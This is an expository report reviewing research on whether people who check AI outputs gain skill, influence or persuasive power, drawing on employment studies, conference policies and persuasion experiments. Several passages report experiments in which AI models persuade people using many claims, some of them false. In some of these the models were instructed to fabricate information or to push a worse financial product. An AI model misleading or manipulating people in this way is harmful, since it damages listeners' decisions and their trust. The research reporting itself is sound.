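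To test directly whether using AI changes how well people check it, researchers could give people AI answers with deliberate errors, let them check however they like, and repeat the test after several months of normal AI use. By recording which answers people checked and which errors they found, researchers could distinguish a loss of habit from a loss of skill. A comparison group without AI would show how much habit and skill change without its use.

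### Whether the loop closes

If people become worse at finding errors, they won't necessarily check less. Huang and colleagues' model of delegation gives mixed results. The table shows how much a worker would choose to check at different levels of verification reliability. It uses the same numbers as for Leo and Hana, with an AI that is right 65 per cent of the time.

| Verification reliability | Best checking effort | Share of AI errors noticed |
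|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 8% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0% |

A strong checker whose reliability falls from 1.0 to 0.5 notices fewer errors but puts in the same effort, and so stays in practice. Below 0.5, each further loss of reliability also reduces effort. If the skill depends on regular checking, a weak checker could then drift towards not checking at all, while a strong checker's ability stays roughly the same. The gap between them would grow, as the claim predicts, but mostly because the weak checker gets worse.

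This assumes that people know how good they are at checking. Someone who wrongly believes they are improving has no reason to stop checking. But noticing fewer errors could also lead people to check less, because it makes the AI look more accurate than it is. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 100 answers wrong. A person who notices 12 of the errors will think it is right 88 per cent of the time. A person who notices only 5 will think it is right 95 per cent of the time, and so will have more reason to trust it.

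The closest evidence on this last step is about how often people use AI rather than how often they check it. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people who had just been required to use AI for two small tasks were more likely to choose it for the next ones than people who had worked alone. Using AI can therefore quickly lead to more use, but these participants had no time to lose a skill, so something other than weaker ability must have changed their behaviour.

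## Whether checking AI brings more say over decisions

People who can catch an AI's errors do not automatically get to decide what happens to its work. Somebody has to approve a forecast before it becomes a company's plan, or code before it goes live. If AI lets everyone in an office produce a plausible draft, the person who must approve it has more control over the result than the people who can write one. People who check AI's work could gain authority if colleagues learn whose approval they can rely on and start sending important matters to them.

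Many people have the power to approve work because of their rank, whether or not they know enough to check it. *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on how people explore subjects with chatbots, compares the user to a manager with a junior colleague. A manager who doesn't know enough to judge the junior's work is only approving it.

### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI is making it very cheap to carry out any task whose results a machine can measure, while checking those results still takes human time and experience. They expect pay and profits to shift towards people and firms that can verify AI's work and accept liability for it.

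In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

cost of checking = w × t / S

where:

- w is the checker's wage, which rises with experience.
- t is the feedback delay, or how long it takes for the truth about a result to come out. This is a fraction of a second for some programming errors and years for an investment in a new company.
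- S is the checker's experience, which allows an expert to foresee a result without waiting for it.

A firm has a verification budget for each task, which is the most it is willing to pay for checking. The two costs together divide work into four kinds.

| | Checking fits the budget | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does the work and people check it | Firms are tempted to use AI without proper checks |
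| Hard to automate | People do the work and others can check it | People do work that others can't readily check |

Under this formula, the best checker is not always the cheapest. Suppose the feedback delay is two hours. Checking costs $80 if a junior reviewer with an experience of 1 earns $40 an hour. With a senior reviewer whose experience is 4, it costs $60 at a wage of $120 an hour, but $100 at $200 an hour. Catalini and colleagues think experts' wages could rise faster than their efficiency, in which case firms would let AI do some of the riskiest work without expert review.

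How much a firm spends on checking depends heavily on who bears the losses from mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire experts where failure is expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Firms have less reason to pay for checking when mistakes harm other people or the harm takes years to appear. An expert's bargaining power may therefore depend as much on liability law as on skill.

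The theory depends on checking remaining difficult. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as mathematical proofs, where checking can be far easier than finding the answer. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, lets a computer check every step. Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that somebody still has to make sure the theorem written in Lean is the intended one. That job is important, but much smaller than checking the whole proof by hand.

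The theory also assumes that AI can't take over most of the checking. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI tools can already improve the speed and quality of reviews in theoretical computer science. Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI checker may share blind spots with the AI it checks, but they do not measure how often. If their blind spots mostly differ, human checking will be less scarce than the theory predicts.

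Skill at checking AI may not bring lasting power, even if it is scarce. When an expert marks AI answers as right or wrong, those marks can become training data for a system that replaces the expert. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Each expert has a reason to keep selling their judgement, because holding back achieves little if other experts keep selling theirs. They also predict that a few large firms with enough capital to insure AI's work may come to dominate high-quality verification. In such a firm, an expert might find the errors while executives decide which risks to accept.

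### Junior and senior jobs

If judgement is becoming scarcer than drafting, firms should want fewer people to write drafts and at least as many as before to judge them. Two large American studies found changes in employment that fit this prediction, although neither measured whether workers checked AI outputs.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements to follow about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms between 2015 and 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work or operate it. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7 per cent of the firms and about 16 per cent of the jobs.

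Junior employment followed parallel trends at adopting and other firms until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9 per cent at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead measured from the date of each firm's first such advertisement, junior employment was 8 per cent lower after eight quarters.

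*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month to compare occupations by how much of the work AI could do, not by whether firms had adopted it. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

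The gap was 15 per cent on the same measure a year earlier. Earlier versions of the study had main results of 13 and 16 per cent, but those figures were adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing them with 19 per cent would exaggerate the growth.

Critics have suggested that higher interest rates explain the fall in entry-level hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that unexpected changes in interest rates affected junior employment differently at firms that adopted AI.

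The gap in the payroll study shrinks when the researchers account for each occupation's education level. The gap is also larger than in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI. They also warn that studies of adopting firms, such as Hosseini and Lichtinger's, have trouble separating the effect of AI from whatever led those firms to adopt it.

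The timing is also puzzling, because junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. If those firms overestimated what AI would soon do, the fall could be temporary.

Seniority is a poor measure of whether someone checks AI outputs. In both studies, employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. A hiring slowdown affects people starting their careers most, even if employers place no value on the judgement of existing staff. A senior employee may also accept every AI answer unchecked and keep the job because of client relationships, experience or the cost of dismissal.

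At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI could do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs, but tasks typical of senior jobs did not become measurably more common there. Promotions of junior staff rose only slightly. AI therefore doesn't seem to have given junior employees much more responsibility, however well they checked its work.

Pay data offer little support for the idea that checkers have gained bargaining power. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment came through the number of jobs rather than base pay. A scarcity of good checkers should eventually raise their wages. However, base pay excludes bonuses, and a small group of sought-after reviewers could gain without noticeably changing the average.

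None of these studies measured whether checking AI outputs gives people more influence over decisions. The employment studies counted jobs. The experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Jones and colleagues recorded whether participants followed an AI's answer, but not whether other people followed the participants' answers. The Kenyan business owners already made their own decisions. The case that checking increases influence therefore rests on theory and indirect evidence.

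### Responsibility without power

People who sign off on AI work can be blamed for its errors without having the power to prevent them. Catalini and colleagues describe the expert reviewer as someone paid partly to be responsible for the outcome. This role is valuable if the reviewer can refuse to sign, but dangerous if refusing means missing a deadline that someone else set.

Suppose Elena and Victor each review work that contains 20 errors. Elena finds 12 but can only advise her manager, who acts on a quarter of her warnings, so her checking corrects three. Victor finds five and can stop the work until someone fixes them, so his checking corrects all five. Victor has more influence, although Elena is much better at finding errors. If the remaining errors in the work she reviewed cause trouble, she will be on record as the reviewer.

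If the manager compares Elena's warnings with what later happens and finds that they were often right, he may start to act on more of them. But the benefit of checking is often hard to see. When somebody stops a bad contract, people notice the delay but never find out how much the contract would have cost.

Checking also takes time, so a firm that checks may lose work to a faster rival. Suppose one consultancy checks its reports and sells ten a month, of which 2 per cent are faulty. Another skips most checks and sells 20, of which 10 per cent are faulty. At $5,000 a report, the second firm takes in $50,000 more a month but delivers 1.8 more faulty reports. Ignoring other costs, it makes more money than the first unless each faulty report costs more than about $28,000.

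Clients might pay more for checked reports if they could recognise them. Catalini and colleagues warn that buyers often can't, so cheap unchecked work may drive out better work. They suggest that strict liability, compulsory insurance and reliable records of how a product was made could reward careful firms. These changes to market rules would make checking more valuable without improving anyone's ability to check.

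### A conference with twice as many papers

Universities may judge researchers by how many papers they write. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow repeats a saying that "Deans can't read but they can count", and adds that his colleagues too often count papers too. As a department chair, he asked applicants for faculty jobs to send a single paper, but he is not sure that anybody always read it. In such a system, a researcher who spends a month checking one AI-assisted proof may lose a job to someone who submits five.

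The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and lists 1,665 for its 2027 conference. If three members of the 99-person programme committee read each paper, each member would now have about 50 papers to read, compared with 24 at the old level of submissions.

The committee had expected more papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee worried that it could not discuss so many papers properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that authors would give talks without being able to answer basic questions. The total number of papers does not show how many AI wrote, or how many authors failed to understand theirs.

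The new rules limit each person to five submissions and make the papers and their authors' names public. Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven for each committee member, so the committee can test understanding in fairly little time. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

An author can explain a proof clearly without having noticed a mistake in it, and only one author has to appear in the video. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, welcomes the video as a check on understanding and a deterrent to papers made from a few prompts. It also warns that judging papers by their videos could hurt non-native English speakers. STOC says the written paper remains the main thing under review.

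Understanding may now count for more at STOC, but only because its organizers changed the rules. According to the call for papers, the committee will also give substantial weight to clear writing and may reject a badly explained paper without a full review. The committee holds these powers. Authors who check their work may benefit from them, but nobody knows yet, because the conference won't announce its decisions until February 2027.

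Limits on volume can also protect people who already have a reputation. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, allows most authors 20 papers each but only one from an author who has never published at a major conference in the field. Some limit is understandable, since ICLR's submissions rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year, according to the STOC committee. But an established author who checks nothing can still submit 20 times as many papers as a newcomer who checks everything.

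A proposal on hiring links understanding to careers more directly. A group of theory faculty recommends that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk. Fortnow supports the idea. Candidates could still submit any number of earlier works, which would favour those with a long list from before the cut-off. If departments follow the advice, comparing whom they hire before and after the change could show whether understanding has come to matter more in hiring.

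### The freedom to say no

In *The Future is Analog (If You Can Afford It)*, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2024) suggests that power lies instead in "analog privilege", the ability of people at the top of society to get human treatment where everyone else has to deal with an automated system. For example, most job applicants have to get past software that sorts résumés, while recruiters approach candidates for top positions personally.

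Meta's cross-check programme gave a fraction of one per cent of users up to four layers of human review before the company removed their posts. The posts stayed up during the review, which is when new material attracts the most attention. An automated system could remove ordinary users' posts immediately. Meta did not choose the prominent users for their skill at spotting the system's mistakes, and it did not tell them they were receiving extra review.

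These examples concern people whom AI systems judge, not people who use AI to do their work. Lévesque extends the argument to the workplace in a forthcoming paper. It argues, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, that elites can resist handing their thinking over to AI, while entry-level workers face pressure to do so and see their professional growth stunted. For instance, a partner in a law firm can spend an afternoon reading the original cases, but a junior lawyer whose firm expects AI-speed work may not have time to.

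People may be able to check AI outputs because they already have authority over their time and tools, rather than gaining authority by checking. If so, a survey would find that influential people check more, even if checking had never made anyone influential. Senior programmers at Ant Group used the AI tool less than juniors, which fits Lévesque's argument, but they may have needed it less.

An employer could test whether influence comes from checking AI work or from the power to stop it by running a trial among employees of the same rank. It could randomly assign one group to get protected time to check AI work and the right to decline to use AI, and a second group to get the same, plus the power to hold back work they considered unsafe. It could then record over a year how often managers adopted each person's recommendations. If only the second group gained influence, the power to stop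 work would matter more than the checking itself.

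## Whether checking AI makes people more persuasive or harder to persuade

People who can't stop a piece of work can still try to convince the person who can. Checking AI outputs might make them harder to mislead, and it might make their own arguments more convincing because more of what they say is true. They could easily get one benefit without the other. For example, someone may recognize every false claim an opponent makes in a debate and still fail to persuade an audience that believes the opponent.

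### How persuasive AI is in conversation

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. The odds that people agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81 per cent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it (95% confidence interval 26 to 161 per cent). On the five-point scale, the average difference was about 0.36. GPT-4 without the information was not detectably more persuasive than a human.

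The apparent advantage of personalised arguments in the experiment could be due to chance. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A much larger study also suggests that personalisation matters little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, in which tailoring arguments to the listener added only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

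Later experiments compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people of proven skill at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a British policy question by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The table shows how far their agreement moved towards the persuader's side on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

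| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the questions themselves, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two studies was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI. In a separate experiment on real donations, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

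Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. All the persuaders were strangers writing to paid participants, so a trusted friend or doctor might do better against AI than the debaters did.

### What checking could do for a listener

A listener has little chance to check an AI's claims during such a conversation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. Listeners couldn't rely on their instincts either. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

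Prior knowledge may offer some protection against AI persuasion. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the question and 5.4 among those who knew more. But human persuaders may have done better with knowledgeable listeners, so this comparison can't show how well knowledge protects people from AI. Of the 14 characteristics that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, only prior knowledge and initial opinion detectably changed the advantage. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking) helped people resist persuasion, but the researchers had told participants not to look anything up.

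Most political questions have no agreed right answer, which makes it hard to say whether a listener who changed their mind made a mistake. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by asking people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always better for the amount they had decided to invest. Both funds tracked the same index. An investor who paid in x each period would end up with

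(x − β)(1 − α) × growth

where β is the commission on each payment and α is the share of the final value that the provider keeps. Growth was the same for both funds, so only the fees mattered.

Suppose provider A charges a commission of $1 and keeps 10 per cent at the end, while provider B charges $5 and keeps 2 per cent. For someone who pays in $100 each time, B is better, leaving $93.10 (95 × 0.98) against A's $89.10 (99 × 0.90). For someone who pays in $20, A is better, leaving $17.10 against $14.70. The two are equal at $50. An investor who did this calculation would know which provider to choose, whatever anyone recommended.

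A chatbot built on GPT-5 mini raised the share of people who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when instructed to promote that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when instructed to promote the worse one. At those rates, access to the chatbot improves choices on average only if it promotes the better fund more than about 55 per cent of the time (29.3 ÷ (23.6 + 29.3)). Human advisers, who earned a commission for promoting one of the funds, also influenced people in both directions, but less.

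Disclosing a chatbot's conflict of interest did little to reduce its influence. When Greubel and colleagues told people that the chatbot came from a bank with a stake in the decision, its influence was just as strong. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61 per cent of shoppers chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice. When the chatbot disclosed the sponsorship, 55.5 per cent still did.

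Even perfect fact-checking might leave a listener fairly easy to persuade. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with 29.7 per cent of its claims false. If every claim contributed equally, a listener who ignored all the false ones would still move by about 11 points. That movement may be reasonable, since people should sometimes change their minds when they hear new facts. But a persuader can mislead people by choosing only the true facts that favour one side.

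A listener who discovers one false claim might distrust all the others, so checking might offer more protection than this calculation suggests. These experiments can't settle the question because none compared listeners who could look claims up with listeners who couldn't.

### Many claims, true or false

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned 19 language models different persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers then used an AI model with web search to assess 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers reviewed a sample of its ratings.

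The instruction to present facts made some models less accurate. When given this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78 per cent were accurate. The next table compares the average condition with the most persuasive ones. The numbers of true and false claims are calculated from the other figures.

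| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were false | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| True claims | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| False claims | 0.9 | 6.6 |

Listeners in the most persuasive conditions heard about three times as many true claims, and about seven times as many false ones, as listeners in the average condition.

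Being false doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The results suggest that false claims are a by-product of making so many claims.

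*Tailored Truths* (2025), a possible exception, instructed some AI debaters to present statistics that looked as realistic as possible. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a debater that combined invented statistics with personalisation beat human-written arguments by nearly 20 percentage points, while a standard AI debater only matched people. Because that debater used both techniques, its success doesn't show that the invented statistics were responsible.

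If true and false claims persuade equally well, a speaker gets no immediate reward from an audience for checking them. Replacing false claims with true ones would take time but wouldn't make the speaker less persuasive, whereas deleting them could. Suppose an AI supplies 37 claims and 11 are false. In the 2026 experiments, limiting the AI to human speed and message length cut its claims from 37 to 12 and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If equal percentage cuts in the number of claims reduce the effect by equal amounts, deleting the 11 false claims would reduce it by about 1.3 points. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, which implies a reduction of 3.3 points.

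The time checking takes may be the greater disadvantage. At two minutes a claim, checking all 37 would take 74 minutes, enough for someone who doesn't check to have five 14-minute conversations. This matters less for a campaigner who can check facts once and use them with hundreds of voters than for someone who needs new facts for every conversation.

The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation, though. It predicted differences in persuasiveness between conditions very well in the 2026 experiments, and better than the number of accurate claims did. But the coached debaters made only about four or five claims per conversation and were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made about 12. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage, less than its human opponents, and still did at least as well.

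The evidence is mixed on whether confident language helps explain AI's persuasive advantage. If it does, checking could put people at a disadvantage by leading them to hedge. An earlier experiment, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), linked part of AI's advantage to emphatic words. In the 2026 experiments, however, AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, and differences in emphasis and hedging did not explain its lead.

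### People who argue with AI's help

Most of these experiments compared AI with people, but workers who check AI outputs usually use AI to help them argue. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) studied more than 1.1 million complaints that Americans made about financial companies between 2015 and 2024. By March 2024, detection software classed 9.8 per cent of new complaints as probably written with AI. Companies gave relief, such as a refund, in 49.3 per cent of these cases, compared with 39.9 per cent of complaints that people had probably written themselves.

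People who used AI might have had stronger complaints anyway. To address this, Shin and colleagues used differences between neighbourhoods in internet access and in how many residents spoke another language at home, both of which predicted AI use. They estimate that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if these differences affected relief solely through AI use. That assumption can't be proved, but the same differences did not predict relief before ChatGPT existed.

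The researchers also ran three experiments in which 1,010 people judged complaints that ChatGPT had edited without changing the facts. Judges were more willing to offer compensation for the edited versions, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in the first two experiments. The difference was 0.17 when the edited and original complaints were the same length. All the judges in the last two experiments had worked in finance.

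In this setting, AI helped people present their cases better, and it seems to have narrowed a gap, because the analysis suggests that people who were otherwise less likely to get relief were more likely to use AI. People complaining about their own bank accounts already know most of the facts. They only need to check that the AI hasn't changed any, which is much easier than checking 37 claims about immigration.

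The coached debaters learned from AI but could not use it while arguing. They practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made about 54 per cent more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting, so the experiment did not test how well debaters would do by selecting the best parts of an AI draft.

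*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation experiment that varied whether people could review the AI's proposals. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips. Each chip was worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different optional form of AI help. An adviser suggested moves that the player could edit or ignore, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate acted without the player's approval.

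In the adviser games, accepted trades that began with an AI suggestion created an average of 3.20 units of value for the two traders, compared with 2.68 for trades that players devised alone. But players often changed or ignored the suggestions, and groups with the adviser did no better overall than earlier groups without AI. Groups with the delegate did better, although the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, 44 per cent of players preferred the adviser, while 19 per cent preferred the delegate.

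This suggests that human review can make AI proposals worse, but it is weak evidence about checking facts. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took about 11 of those seconds to respond. Zhu and colleagues also measured the value of trades, so a player could score well by offering a better deal, without being more persuasive.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to check their AI's claims, so they can't show whether checking makes people more or less persuasive. Researchers could test this directly by giving all participants the same AI draft with known errors. One group would send it unchanged, a second would have 20 minutes to check the facts, and a third would have 20 minutes to improve the style. Researchers could then measure the audience's opinions immediately, and again after telling the audience which claims were false.

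### Whether accuracy pays through reputation

The second measurement matters because accuracy may make people more persuasive later, when audiences learn whom they can trust. Suppose two commentators, Ines and Karl, each use AI to write about the economy. Ines checks her claims and gets 90 per cent of them right, while Karl doesn't check his and gets 70 per cent right. If readers find out the truth about only five claims from each, Karl will look at least as accurate as Ines about a third of the time. If they find out about 50 from each, that chance falls to less than 1 per cent.

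How well reputation works therefore depends on how many claims the audience can eventually test. It works best where people deal with each other repeatedly and results come quickly, as with a supplier who promises delivery dates, but poorly for distant results such as a policy's effect in 2040. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser's past errors made people warier only if they had learned the right answers.

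The reward may also come too late. A voter or donor acts soon after hearing an argument, and a correction six months later doesn't reverse the vote or return the money. The person behind an anonymous account can start again under a new name, while a consultant who expects to serve the same client for ten years has much more to lose.

Better records could strengthen the reward for accuracy. The research organisation Forethought imagines tools that would show anyone's record of accuracy within a few clicks. Such a tool could raise the number of Ines's tested claims from five to 50. But readers would still have to care about differences in accuracy, and much of what people argue about would remain untested.

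### When beliefs move beyond testing

*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) suggests how a good record could stop bringing benefits even after everyone knows about it. Gooen posted the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum and labelled it "speculative fiction". It offers no evidence that events will unfold this way.

In the story, different political groups in 2028 use AI systems that share their outlook. Some academics and hedge funds use a more accurate system, which is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. People give their AI systems money to bet against one another, and users of the accurate system win at first. Their advantage then shrinks for three reasons:

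1. All the systems come to agree about precise facts in the near future, which leaves less to bet on.
2. The losing systems develop worldviews in which the bets are invalid or unimportant.
3. They also develop worldviews that are extremely hard to test.

Suppose users of the accurate system make 100 bets of $100 at even odds and win 60 of them, for a profit of $2,000. If the systems later agree on 80 of the 100 questions, leaving 20 to bet on, and the users win 60 per cent of those bets, their profit falls to $400. If their opponents then refuse those bets too, the users earn nothing, even though they may be as accurate as before.

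The first of these changes is good, because the bets have moved everyone closer to the truth. Gooen expects many short-term decisions to become very good as a result. The danger is in questions that no bet can settle, such as what a fair society looks like. In the story, AI systems compete hardest for undecided people, because they are easier to win over than committed believers, and most people eventually settle on one system permanently.

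The scenario assumes that committed people are very hard to persuade. The 2026 persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt this. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI that argued for it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders. But the researchers chose which side the AI took. In the scenario, people choose an AI that already agrees with them, so they may never talk to one that argues against them.

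## Whether aids to checking narrow the gap

An aid to checking can help people on average and still widen the gap between them. If a program prompts everyone to think harder about an AI's answers, people who enjoy thinking hard may benefit most. Researchers call this an intervention-generated inequality.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested for this effect in an experiment with 199 American adults. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates.

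Some designs showed the suggestion immediately. Three others, which the researchers called cognitive forcing functions, were meant to interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. People had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs picked the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People without AI were right 49 per cent of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. Across all questions, the designs made no detectable difference to accuracy, which suggests that people using them also followed fewer of the AI's correct suggestions.

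Buçinca and colleagues then split participants into halves by need for cognition. The table shows how each half did when the AI was wrong.

| Need for cognition | Result | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% |
| Low | Right ingredient to remove | 9% | 26% |
| High | Best replacement as well | 2% | 11% |
| Low | Best replacement as well | 3% | 6% |

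On the full task, the forcing designs added 9 points for the half of participants with a higher need for cognition and 3 points for the other half, and only the larger gain was statistically significant. The two halves had done equally badly when the suggestion appeared immediately, so the forcing designs seem to have created a gap. An aid can do this by helping some people succeed at a task that nearly everyone had failed.

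The evidence that the benefits were unequal is weak, though. The researchers tested the gain in each half separately but did not test whether the two gains differed. Their published figures imply a difference of about 6 points with a standard error of about 4, which could easily be due to chance. The gains in finding the right ingredient were closer, at 21 and 17 points.

People with a high need for cognition also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others rated both about equally. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter designs might work for people less inclined to think hard, who might also accept them.

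### AI that sometimes withholds advice

An AI system can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. Their 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they answered alone, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer.

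One group received AI advice on every question. The other group learned beforehand that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and on two of the middle four questions they saw the message "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two questions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 38.2 per cent accepted the advice if the AI had always given it, and 53.3 per cent if it had sometimes withheld it. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent. That fall could be due to chance, but the difference in how the two groups responded to withheld advice probably was not (p = 0.016). The two changes almost cancel out across the whole sample, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that withholding advice made no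 difference.

Self-rated experts also found the decisions less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes withheld advice. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice wears down people who weigh every suggestion against their own opinion. But they estimate that the lighter mental burden explains only about 2 points of the 15-point rise in the experts' acceptance.

This experiment measured whether people accepted the AI's advice, not whether they checked it. The advice was always right, and the researchers withheld it at random rather than when the AI was unsure. If an AI makes mistakes, people who accept more of its advice could also accept more of its mistakes. The self-rated experts were not necessarily skilled, either, since people's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the missing advice.

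A system that withheld its doubtful answers would leave users to answer the hardest questions themselves. Asha and Ben, from the earlier example, get 75 and 45 of 100 questions right alone, and 80 each if they accept every answer from the better AI. If that AI withholds 20 answers, 12 of which would have been wrong, it is right on 72 of the remaining 80. If Asha and Ben answer the other 20 at their usual rates, she gets 15 right and he gets nine, for totals of 87 and 81. Both do better than before, but Asha now leads by 6 points. If she also corrects half of the errors in the answers the AI gives, she leads by 10 points whether or not it withholds any.

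### Feedback on how people use AI

Guided tutors protect learning by giving hints instead of answers. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to protect it while keeping the answers available. They asked 704 people in the United Kingdom to practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more without AI. During practice, most participants had an assistant that gave full answers only on request.

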